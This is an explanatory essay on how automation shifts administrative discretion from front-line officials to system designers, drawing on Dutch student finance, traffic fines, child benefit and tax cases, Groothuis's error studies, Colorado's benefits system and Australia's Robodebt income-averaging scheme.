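# From street-level to system-level bureaucracy and the concept of quasi-automation

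## Discretion, automated decisions and the question of who decides

Tax offices, benefit offices and licensing authorities make millions of decisions a year about individual people. For much of the twentieth century, officials made those decisions case by case, and the law often left them room to choose. Since the 1960s, agencies have handed a growing share of the work to software, which at first stored files and printed letters and later worked out the decisions themselves. Scholars of public administration have asked who or what now holds the officials' former power to choose, and whether officials who still sign decisions in these agencies really make them.

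An early case is the Dutch student grants office, where by the early 1980s a computer proposed a decision on each application, which an official could accept or reject. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, as they had been when they knew most of their students and the head of the department could turn down an applicant he had seen arriving by car. In practice, as the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis recount in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

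### What discretion is

Discretion is the freedom to choose between permissible outcomes when applying a rule to a case. A fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit leaves no discretion, because the speed determines the fine. A rule that lets an authority license any "fit and proper person" leaves a good deal, because two conscientious officials can read the same file and lawfully reach different decisions.

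The wording of a statute usually shows when an official has discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists the signs. The decision-maker "may" do something, has a range of options, must apply a broad standard such as the public interest, or must be satisfied that some condition holds. The facts alone do not settle the outcome in these cases, because the official also decides how much weight each fact deserves. Legislators write such rules so that agencies can fit the result to a person's circumstances.

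### Lipsky's argument that officials make policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of the people who hold this freedom. He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions, such as a teacher, police officer, social worker or judge. Lipsky argued that these people make policy, although their job is to carry it out. A welfare worker who reads a rule strictly affects a few families, but if the whole office reads it that way, the strict reading becomes the policy, even if the legislature intended something else.

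Lipsky traced this to the conditions of the work rather than the character of the workers. Workers have too little time for each case. An observer of one court found that it disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less, and a legal services lawyer with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for only a dozen of them. Hiring more staff does not end the shortage, because demand for a service tends to grow to absorb the added capacity. Agencies also have vague or conflicting goals. The regulations of most American welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that nobody could apply more than the basic ones, and officials had to choose which rules to apply.

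A stricter rule may not fix this. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by taking the choice of project away from its staff. Each applicant would receive offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the waiting list. Staff who disliked the plan told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and found lost files for some people but not others. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies to the central office. The plan failed, partly because, according to Lipsky, the workload was too heavy for anyone to supervise the staff properly.

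Lipsky expected discretion to last because much street-level work is too complicated for a programmed format and citizens want an official who can respond to an unusual case. He wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. He allowed for exceptions, such as patrol officers assigned to traffic duty or gun permits, who meet the public but have little discretion. Agencies went on to automate high-volume work governed by if-then rules, so the later history contradicts Lipsky less than it may seem to.

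### How the state came to restrain officials

Political thinkers had long worried about officials having this much power over other people's income and liberty. The economist Friedrich Hayek feared an apparatus that would leave the individual helpless. European states responded with several layers of control, which Bovens and Zouridis describe mainly for the Netherlands. Legislatures required administrative acts to rest on general, published rules, and legal principles such as equality and proportionality limited what an official could do within a rule. Inside the agency, a superior had to sign decisions, and non-standard cases went to someone more senior. Municipal welfare offices also had legal staff review decisions before they took effect. Afterwards, citizens could file an objection with the agency, a procedure that Dutch law makes mandatory, and could then go to an administrative court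 without having to hire a lawyer.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) write in *Automated Discretion* that until the end of the 1980s the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs, few extensive audits and hardly any external accountability. Office culture was the main restraint on officials. In student grants, then, the computer had taken over most of the official's choices before outside review of those choices was fully in place.

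Hierarchy, internal review, objection and appeal also share the premise that somebody looked at an individual case and made a decision. A superior can refuse to sign the decision, and a court can ask for the reasons. But a programmer who turns a rule into code may never see a case.

### What the software does and what it leaves to people

How much remains for the official depends on how the program reaches its result and on what the agency then does with that result.

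A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote beforehand. If a statute sets child benefit by the child's age, a programmer enters the ages and amounts, and the program looks up the child's age and calculates the payment. Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax worked this way and used nothing that anyone would call artificial intelligence. Even so, the systems were hard to inspect. Both had grown by additions over many years, and the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

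A program that learns from data finds statistical patterns in records of past cases that people supply. The agency then applies those patterns to new cases, for example to estimate how likely a tax return is to be wrong. No official or programmer writes the rule that turns the facts of a case into a score. An agency can use this technique alongside written rules. The Dutch tax administration used predefined fraud-risk rules to select returns for manual checking, and planned to replace those rules with data analysis while keeping the tax calculation rule-based.

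Either kind of program can support a decision or make it. In decision support, the software may show an official the relevant law, fetch facts from other databases, draft a preliminary assessment or recommend an outcome, and the official then decides. In full automation, the output takes effect without human judgement at the point of decision. Norway pays child benefit this way, as Raso and Adelmant describe in *Bureaucracy*. Software identifies the recipients from government databases and pays them without a claim form or a caseworker.

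Many agencies combine automated and human decisions. In a Canadian programme that Raso and Adelmant also discuss, a tool approves tourist-visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens when it finds low-risk characteristics, and an official reviews only the applications that it flags. The Dutch computer decided 77 percent of child-benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because a case had international aspects and the database lacked the facts. An assessment of automation therefore has to cover each route that a case can take, and should include who or what chose the route, because a single answer for the whole agency is of little use.

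Where the law grants discretion, full automation is legally risky. Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded in 2004 that automated decision-making is generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion, because a program may fetter a power that the law meant someone to exercise with an open mind. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore advises agencies not to automate discretion until they have independent legal advice.

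### Two claims about where the decision went

Bovens and Zouridis claimed that when software takes over routine cases, discretion moves from the front line to the design of the system. To write the program, somebody has to give every vague term in the law a definite meaning, choose among competing definitions and decide which databases to link. Each choice then governs every case the system handles. They therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. Such choices can be legally wrong. A Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel-expenses scheme built into the student-grants system.

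Whether discretion "moves" is open to dispute. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion. He warns that automation reduces the discretion that the legislature and the public expect someone to exercise. On that view, some of the official's discretion may be lost rather than passed to programmers. Raso and Adelmant instead describe discretion as dispersed. Claimants fill in the forms, employers supply wage data, caseworkers characterise what they enter and designers build the system, so each has a share in the result. Formal authority, however, has stayed where it was. Zouridis and colleagues point out that a minister or senior manager must still approve each new application or link between systems.

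These objections narrow the claim but don't refute it. Bovens and Zouridis limited it to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. For those large agencies it is a good first hypothesis, but researchers still have to check it in each one.

A separate claim is that when an official remains in the process, their signature can hide an automated decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, named this quasi-automation, meaning an otherwise automated process that includes a human only to confirm the machine's output. His cases include border police who search passengers on an algorithm's recommendation and Facebook content moderators. The Dutch grants official of the early 1980s also fits the description.

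Early evidence suggested that a person in this position may be a weak safeguard. A 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that a half-automated agency may be constitutionally worse than one run by officials or one run by software.

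However, a pressed button proves little by itself, because an official who has checked a correct proposal and agrees with it presses the same button as one who has not looked. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the official could have done and what he or she does when the machine is wrong.

### Why the answer matters

The official who signs off on a decision tends to be liable for it, even when they could not in practice disagree and the choice was in effect someone else's. Wagner observes that police officers are held personally responsible for mistakes in searches that an algorithm suggested, while no framework existed for holding the software's developers liable for its errors.

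What a person needs to challenge on appeal depends on who or what made the decision. If an official misjudged the facts, a second official can reassess them. If a program misinterprets the law, a second official who relies on it will repeat the error, and everyone else in the same position will have received the same wrong decision. Some legal protections cover only solely automated decisions, and an organisation may try to avoid them by adding a human to the process.

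Political control is a separate difficulty, because design choices look technical and seldom come before a parliament. Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that building and linking these systems is a form of legislation, and that parliament should be able to check and adjust it. Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues reported that nobody had systematically explored whether democratic checks on IT developers had grown stronger. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry had found that political control of government IT was still quite limited.

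### The order of the questions

Anyone asking who decides in a particular agency should examine the agency before the individual official, because the system's design determines what is left for the official to do.

1. Does an official handle each case freely, handle it through fixed forms and decision trees, or see it only after a complaint?
2. When the agency turned the law into software, which choices did people make, who made them and who approved them?
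3. If the system scores people or learns from data, who chose the data, the outcome to predict and the score at which something happens?
4. What can front-line staff still influence through the facts they enter and the categories they pick?
5. Where an official confirms the output, does he or she have the time, information, training and authority to reach a different result?
6. How often does the official change the output, and does he or she catch the machine's mistakes?
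7. Which legal rights and duties depend on the answers?
8. If the human part turns out to be nominal, should the agency give the official real power over the outcome, or treat the decision as automated and protect the citizen in some other way?

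## Classifying an agency as street-level, screen-level or system-level

Bovens and Zouridis sorted large public agencies into three types by how much of each case officials still handle. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials assess each case themselves and use computers, if at all, only to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through fixed digital forms and decision trees that leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and staff design, link and maintain the systems. They compared the three types on six points.

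| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What the technology does | Records data | Assesses cases and moves them along a virtual assembly line | Runs and controls the whole process and communicates with citizens |
| Human interference with individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Organisational backbone | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
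| Organisational boundaries | Strict towards other organisations | Strict inside the agency and towards others | Fluid inside the agency and towards others |
| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion, one legal framework | Detailed rules, little discretion, one legal framework | Detailed rules, no discretion in carrying them out, exchange between legal fields |

The backbone is the group of staff on whom the agency's work mainly depends. Boundaries are strict when a grants office keeps its own files, and fluid when it takes an applicant's income straight from the tax authority's database. In the last column, "none" describes only routine cases, because an official still looks at a case when a citizen complains or objects. "No discretion" in the same column applies to the staff who carry out the rules, not to the system's designers.

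### Student finance

From the early twentieth century, the Netherlands gave scholarships to gifted young people without money, which the Ministry of Education regarded more as a favour than a right. Officials at the State Student Grants Department had to decide whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and their judgments also affected the size of the scholarship. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes they rang students to ask how they were doing, or asked a dean about their progress.

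In the mid-1960s the department installed its first computers, which stored information about students and printed the officials' decisions. As the grant scheme grew and applications multiplied, the computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s officials were only pressing a button to accept the computers' decisions.

The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out in great detail how applications were to be assessed. The ministry's student finance directorate became an independent organisation, the Informatiseringsbank, and form processors replaced the officials who had allocated grants. The processors typed students' forms into a computer, which made the decision and printed it without further input. The organisation kept a few street-level bureaucrats, who assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

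Around 1996 the organisation restructured again. Many students were complaining, and employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Different schemes also ran on different computer systems, so the same student could appear in several of them. The organisation, renamed Informatiebeheergroep, began to build one system for all its schemes and to link it to income data from the tax authority and personal data from the municipalities. Students increasingly entered their own details, by floppy disk, modem or internet, and form-processing jobs began to disappear. The remaining staff developed systems or answered questions at a help desk.

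The computer was already making the decisions in 1986, but Bovens and Zouridis call the organisation of that period screen-level because employees still typed in the forms. The move to a system-level bureaucracy ten years later removed the typing but little judgement, since employees had hardly any left. Anyone classifying an agency should therefore ask separately who handles the file and who or what determines the outcome, because a large office can have many people working on cases and none deciding them.

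### Why standardising one step standardises the step before it

Bovens and Zouridis explain the unintended decline of officials' discretion by the way automation spreads backwards through a process. The department began by automating the last step, printing the decision. A template letter works only if decisions fall into known categories, so the department had to define them. Officials then had to use a standard method to assign each case to a category. A standard method uses the same facts every time, so the department could specify in advance which information it needed and collect it on a fixed form.

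Suppose a template lists ten grounds for reducing a grant. An official with an eleventh reason, good or bad, must fit it into one of the ten or drop it. If none of the ten grounds depends on a particular fact, the form does not need a field for it, and the next official will not learn of it.

The pressure can also affect the statute itself. Zouridis and colleagues observe that the detailed rules in such agencies match the algorithms as closely as possible, and that the law changes where necessary to make them fit. The 1986 Act is consistent with this. Ministers and politicians approved the rule changes and paid for the computers, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they never openly debated whether the transformation was desirable. A compulsory template or list of reasons can therefore be an early sign of a screen-level bureaucracy, even where officials formally decide everything.

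### Traffic fines before and after 1990

Dutch traffic enforcement changed much faster. Until 1990, a police officer who saw a speeding car stopped it, spoke to the driver and chose between a warning and a ticket, partly on the impression the driver made. The ticket was legally an offer, and a driver who paid it avoided prosecution. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could propose a higher sum, reduce the original one or drop the case. The final stage was a hearing before a subdistrict court judge. The officer, prosecutor and judge could all consider why the driver had been speeding and whether it had been dangerous. From the late 1970s the police and prosecutors kept their records on computers, but they still judged the cases themselves.

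*Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the 1990 traffic-fines act, recounts that the old system was slow and many offenders didn't pay. The act moved minor offences from criminal to administrative law. Officers could now impose a fine at a standard rate instead of offering a settlement, and could fine the registered keeper of a car when nobody knew who had been driving. The second change mattered a great deal for automation, because a speed camera identifies a number plate, while criminal law requires proof of who committed the offence.

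At the same time the government created a central collection agency, the Centraal Justitieel Incassobureau (CJIB). According to Bovens and Zouridis (2002), police staff fed the camera data into a computer and CJIB's systems turned them into fines without human intervention. CJIB employees entered data, verified addresses and handled payments that the computer could not process, which required no legal judgement. The fines did not carry the agency's telephone number. Traffic enforcement became a screen-level bureaucracy "in a single stroke", whereas student finance had taken about twenty years. Like the student finance organisation, CJIB later merged its separate systems and focused on improving and linking them.

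### How traffic fines work now

CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026) counts 7,570,861 fines for 2025, of which 5,494,764 were for speeding. Police had stopped the driver in only 7.8 percent of cases. The other fines were based on the number plate.

Officials nevertheless do more than the 2002 account suggests. According to De Wilde and Nauta, about 75 percent of offences are detected automatically, but enforcement officers at CJIB examine every photograph from the fixed cameras by hand to establish whether it shows an offence. If it does, they impose the fine, and the computer sets the amount from the standard rates. The officers do not have to consider whether the driver was to blame, but they may decide not to impose a fine.

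The public prosecutor considers individual circumstances, such as an illegible road sign or a low income, only if the person appeals, and can cancel or reduce the fine in exceptional cases. Bovens and Zouridis wrote that the law no longer allowed a reduction even for a missing sign, so the present system is somewhat less rigid than the one they described. In 2023 people appealed against just over 6 percent of fines and succeeded in a third of those appeals, so appeals overturned roughly 2 percent of all fines.

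Cameras that detect phone use, introduced in 2025, give software a larger role in selecting what the officer sees. The software looks for a phone in the driver's hand. It forwards only the photographs in which it detects one, according to Security Management's *Focusflitser vergroot pakkans bellen en appen achter het stuur*. IamExpat's *More drivers in the Netherlands receive traffic fines for mobile phone use* reports that a CJIB worker then checks the case before issuing a fine of 440 euros. The worker can reject a false detection but cannot identify a driver whom the software missed.

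These cameras quickly changed how the authorities catch people using phones. They accounted for more than 73,000 of the 248,020 phone fines in 2025, or about three in ten. In the first four months of 2026, they accounted for 79,014 of 134,752, or nearly six in ten, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag* (2026).

One traffic-fines act therefore covers several ways of deciding, and it would be misleading to give them all the same label. A police officer who stops a driver can still give a warning, as a street-level bureaucrat would, but if the officer decides on a fine, they record an offence code on a device and have no say over the amount. In a camera case, an officer who never meets the driver confirms or rejects what a machine has detected. On appeal, a prosecutor assesses the individual case.

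Human involvement can be even more limited and still be lawful. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, compares its registers every day to find vehicles without insurance or a valid inspection. An algorithm identifies suspected offences, and an officer decides whether to impose each fine. In 2015 the appeal court at Arnhem-Leeuwarden held that an authorised officer had not imposed such a fine, because it considered the process fully automated and saw too little evidence to rule out special circumstances. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, holding that an officer could have the power to impose a fine even if nobody had investigated special circumstances.

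De Wilde and Nauta also describe how, under such a process, owners who had not told RDW that their moped lay in pieces in a shed received a new fine for lack of insurance every three months. Some ended up with enormous debts. RDW now imposes these fines twice a year, sends warnings in various situations and contacts people whose fines are piling up. A valid fine in an officer's name is therefore poor evidence that the officer considered the person's situation.

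### Conditions that favour the change

Some agencies are much easier to automate than others, most obviously because of the form of the law they apply. An if-then rule translates readily into a decision tree, but a statute that lists interests for an official to weigh does not. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) report in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* that German agencies may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a legal culture that values certainty and formal equality also makes automation easier, because it produces detailed rules with the exceptions already written in.

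An agency's size and structure also affect whether it automates. An agency with many workers doing similar tasks saves more by automating than one with few cases. Centralisation makes this saving easier to achieve, since dozens of independent offices would each have less reason to build a system. Bovens and Zouridis think even a large, centralised agency makes the change only when legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition, backed by managers who want efficiency.

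These conditions reinforce one another. New systems create pressure to centralise the agency, formalise the law and standardise the work, which makes room for more systems. The conditions are therefore hard to use for prediction, because detailed law may be a result of automation as well as a cause. Both main cases also made the change, so they cannot show which conditions were necessary. Later evidence on traffic fines at least fits the list. When the Dutch justice minister sent the evaluation of the 1990 act to parliament, van Oosten (2026), in *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid*, summarised the evaluation's explanation of the system's success as standardisation, automation and legal protection that is adequate in principle.

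In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues still limited the typology to large decision-making agencies, although they noted that some police forces were already using algorithms to decide where to send officers. A department that processes claims in bulk can also fit the typology, even if the hospital or school it belongs to does not.

### Child benefit and income tax

Zouridis and colleagues update the argument with two more mature cases, which the Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck studied in 2015 and 2016. One was child benefit, where computers made 77 percent of the decisions. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends their data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In a standard case they do nothing else. The computer later changes the amount when the child turns six and twelve, and the parents receive the underlying decision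 only if they ask for it. The result also goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for an income-related supplement.

The other case was income tax, where the computer decided about 90 percent of the 11 million returns submitted each year. Employers' software calculates and withholds much of the tax on wages. The tax authority uses this data to fill in the annual return, which the citizen checks and signs digitally. The authority's decision sets the tax and the person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. For an estimated 3.5 million people who pay wage tax but don't have to file a return, the income figure enters the database directly.

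The percentages are high, but they count easy and hard decisions alike. The computer handled the easy cases and left officials the hard ones, where judgement matters most. The figure for personal returns also covers only part of the tax authority's work. Officials with discretionary powers still handled some of the taxation of small and medium-sized businesses, although an algorithm selected those cases for them.

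In another respect, the percentages understate the computer's influence. An official at a different agency who uses the income figure is relying on an automated decision, even if that official decides everything else in the case. Mistakes that spread between agencies can be hard to undo. Van Eck and colleagues found that a successful objection did not necessarily reverse all the harmful consequences, because the linked systems could not always apply a correction retroactively. Where boundaries between agencies are fluid, a citizen can therefore get a decision corrected at one agency and still face its old effects at another.

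### Errors where the system gives partial support

An agency that automates only part of a decision relies on its officials for the rest. Groothuis and Svensson (2000), in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, studied this in the welfare office of one Dutch municipality. The office used an expert system, a program that applied legal rules to the facts of a case. It presented the official with questions and intermediate conclusions, and drafted an advisory report and a decision letter, which the official could change.

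*Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) reports a study in which researchers drew 30 decisions at random from the 1,145 that the office made on first applications in 1999, and checked each file against legal requirements. They found 25 errors, of which only one occurred in a task that the program fully supported, 16 in tasks that it partly supported, and eight in tasks that it did not support.

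In five of those 16 cases, the program drafted a sanction against a claimant but gave no help in weighing the circumstances that the law required the official to consider, and the officials did not weigh them. In the other 11, the draft letter gave incomplete or incomprehensible reasons, and the officials left them unchanged although they could have corrected them. The officials seem to have treated drafts that looked complete as final decisions.

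The figures do not establish that partial support is worse than none. The sample is small and comes from one office, and the figures are error counts, not error rates. Tasks with incomplete support may have produced more errors partly because there were more of these tasks, or because they were harder.

A second study by Groothuis examined the Dutch planning ministry's housing-benefit system, which processed 75 percent of applications fully automatically. In a random sample of 200 decisions she found no errors of content, which she attributed to rules that were complicated but left no room for judgement. However, 16 of the decisions were poorly explained because some standard blocks of text left out steps in the reasoning. The ministry made 1,031,000 such decisions that year, so if the sample was representative, about 80,000 of them had the same defect. In this study, 19 of the 21 errors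 arose in tasks with full support.

The welfare office thus differed from the housing scheme in its law as well as its software, since its officials had to weigh circumstances and the housing rules were closed. The comparison gives some support to Bovens and Zouridis's worry that half-automated agencies may be the worst arrangement, but it cannot separate the effect of partial automation from the effect of open rules. It still suggests that an investigator should examine the steps where the screen does not prompt the official in a half-automated agency, and the standard text and rules that every case shares in a fully automated one.

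### A checklist for classifying an agency

The investigator should choose one kind of decision, such as a first application for a benefit, and follow some real cases from the first data entry to the decision letter. Organisation charts and job titles are less reliable evidence, because a "case manager" may only enter data from forms.

1. **Which routes can a case take, and how many cases took each last year?** Classify each route separately.
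2. **Who supplies the facts?** An official's own enquiries point to a street-level bureaucracy, an official filling in fixed fields to a screen-level one, and data from citizens or other databases to a system-level one.
3. **Who or what determines the outcome when nobody objects?** If a program does, the official's signature does not make the route street-level.
4. **When does a person first look at the case?** It may be before there is any proposed outcome, when a proposal needs confirming, or only after a complaint.
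5. **Can the official reach a result that the form does not offer?** Ask for a demonstration on the screen, and for a recent case in which it happened.
6. **Which staff does the work depend on?** Find out whether the agency could keep issuing decisions for a month without its case managers, and whether it could change a rule without its system designers.
7. **Which other agencies supply data or use the result?** Check whether a correction reaches all of them.
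8. **Does the law state conditions and results, or interests to weigh?** Open rules on a fully automated route are a warning sign, because somebody must have closed them in the software.

The answers will often point to different types. An income-tax decision may need no official at first but get a full assessment by one if the taxpayer objects, and the investigator should record both. When a program proposes the outcome and an official confirms it, "screen-level" is only a provisional label, because the process may be quasi-automation.

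### The objection that few agencies complete the transition

Critics doubt that many agencies ever become system-level. In *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a master's thesis that systematically reviews the research, Luo (2024) concludes that the move from street-level to system-level bureaucracy "remains largely theoretical, with limited empirical support". Luo finds that technology can hide and alter officials' discretion but does not entirely eliminate human judgement. Organisations that rely heavily on it may never make the full change.

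Earlier Dutch research supports the same conclusion. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which information technology had narrowed inspectors' discretion, but the inspectors protected it by behaving strategically. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who argued in 2007 that officials in system-level bureaucracies keep room for interpretation and that the technology conceals it. Work instructions and management reports had replaced personal contact between front-line staff and the lawyers, policymakers and managers around them. On this account, an agency can look system-level to people at head office because they no longer see what its officials do.

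Even the original cases were unfinished in 2002. The student finance organisation was still developing the computer system that would cover all its schemes, and Bovens and Zouridis wrote partly in the future tense about the staff that a system-level bureaucracy would eventually employ. They expected CJIB to develop in the same direction, but today it has officers who examine camera images.

The objection is persuasive about whole agencies but much weaker about routine decisions within them. Luo accepts that large executive agencies may find the transition easier, and Dutch child benefit and income tax show that software can decide most cases of one kind. Agencies also sometimes keep work manual for reasons other than valuing human judgement. The Social Insurance Bank left some international child-benefit cases to its officials simply because translating a valid reading of the law into code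 was too complicated or expensive.

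## Finding the choices made when law is turned into software

Someone at the Social Insurance Bank decided that certain international child-benefit cases would cost too much to code. That decision was an example of design discretion, the choices people make when they turn law and policy into software, data links, scores or thresholds. In a rule-based system, a person wrote every rule, so an investigator can in principle trace each choice to whoever made it. The investigator can start by taking one sentence of the statute and asking what a programmer had to add before a computer could apply it.

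### What a statute leaves open

Suppose a statute entitles unemployed people to 600 dollars a fortnight. The agency must deduct half of any income above 300 dollars in that fortnight, unless the deduction would cause serious hardship. An official could start applying this rule as written, but a programmer would need several more decisions to code it.

"Income" might mean pay before or after tax, and it might include a gift from a parent. The figures could come from claimants, from payslips or from the tax office. If the source gives only yearly totals, somebody has to decide how much belongs to each fortnight. If the program rounds every payment down to a whole dollar, claimants lose about 50 cents a fortnight on average, which saves an agency with 500,000 claimants about 6.5 million dollars a year. "Serious hardship" has no obvious test. The designers can invent one, such as savings below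 1,000 dollars, send these cases to an official, or give claimants no way to raise the matter. They also have to decide which other agencies will supply or receive the figures.

| Choice | Whom to ask first | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a vague term | Legal policy staff, then the programmers | The written interpretation, the section of the statute it rests on, and any legal advice |
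| Source of the facts | Information managers | The definition of each data field and the purpose for which the supplier collected it |
| Periods and rounding | System designers | The calculation rules, with worked test cases |
| Exceptions to code | Policy staff and whoever estimated the cost | The list of exceptions, including rejected ones, and the part of the technical specification that carries out each |
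| Links to other registers | Developers and managers at both agencies | The data-sharing agreement, the list of recipients and the procedure for corrections |

The source code is a poor substitute for these records. Van Eck and colleagues consider programmers' decision rules unsuitable for checking how an agency interpreted a law or which policy choices it made. Even IT experts could not isolate the rules in the old Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, whose designers had also built algorithms into the digital forms that citizens complete.

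Dutch courts have given citizens a way to demand better records. In 2017 the Council of State ruled on AERIUS, a program authorities used when deciding on permits for activities that raise nitrogen levels, such as keeping more livestock. The court held that the authority must disclose, fully and in time, the choices, data and assumptions behind the program's results. The Supreme Court set a similar standard in 2018 for decisions that rest on an automated process, such as computer-modelled property valuations.

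If an agency has no written interpretation of the law, an investigator can ask it to run invented cases with known correct results through its software. This also works when no person coded the rules. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, mention an American state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules.

### Contested readings and plain mistakes

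Bovens and Zouridis mention a Dutch court ruling on travel expenses, which rejected a reading of the law that the designers of the student-grants system had adopted for every student. The ruling shows that a court can review a definition written into software, provided that somebody appeals and the court can see the definition.

That second condition is often missing. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, and so make new policy without intending to. One of her main examples was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state used to determine eligibility for public benefits. Programmers had embedded distorted versions of the rules in the system, and it kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each small decision. Someone hearing an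 appeal could therefore see that the computer had refused a benefit but could not find the rule responsible.

It is debatable whether such errors count as discretion, since a rule that the law does not contain may end up in the software without anyone choosing it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in American benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention than to intent. An investigator should separate errors from contested readings, because a programmer can correct a plain error, but someone with legal authority has to choose between two defensible readings.

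Colorado's later history shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of errors. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid $9.4 million to the federal government in 2008 because of errors in food assistance. Wrong rules may not explain all of those errors, since a county worker could have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copy data between them by hand. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an antipoverty organisation, was still describing system errors such as outdated financial information and wrong reply deadlines.

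The people who know what a rule does may not work for the agency. The consultancy Deloitte has programmed and maintained the Colorado system since 2018, at a cost of at least 315 million dollars by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). In such a case the investigator should ask for both the agency's instructions to the contractor and the contractor's specification, because a rule that appears only in the specification is probably the contractor's own.

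### A yearly income spread over 26 fortnights

The choice of period can create a debt even when every figure is correct. Suppose that, under the invented statute above, a woman earns 2,600 dollars a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income. She reports this accurately and receives 600 dollars a fortnight in benefit, or 9,600 dollars in all. Her employer accurately tells the tax office that it paid her 26,000 dollars that year.

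The agency's program divides 26,000 dollars by 26 and assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. That is 700 dollars above the limit, so the program deducts 350 and calculates that she should have received only 250 dollars a fortnight. Over 16 fortnights, it puts the overpayment at 5,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

The division is correct, and the method would give the right answer for someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported the dates of the job, because the program could then have divided by 10 and assigned no income to the fortnights on benefit. The debt depends on a date field that the employer had no reason to fill in precisely, since the tax office only needed the yearly total.

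Australia raised debts in this way under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and lasted about four years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain online. If the person did not explain, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program averaged that figure over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

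The department had compared these records before, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and aimed to process most of them without officials. Its designers made the tax data the main evidence of income and left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

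The program's default, which applied when it received no usable answer, mattered most. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the designers could have expected averaging to be the usual route. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. An investigator should therefore ask what a program does when people don't reply or data are missing, and how many cases this affects.

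Averaging used this way was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because it does not coincide with the academic year. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

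Outside reviewers had chances to stop it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the business rules, the written instructions the program follows, and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. Officials had given him a misleading account of the legal advice. Still, testing the rules on an invented case like the woman's would have shown the problem without any legal advice, because her correct debt is known to be zero.

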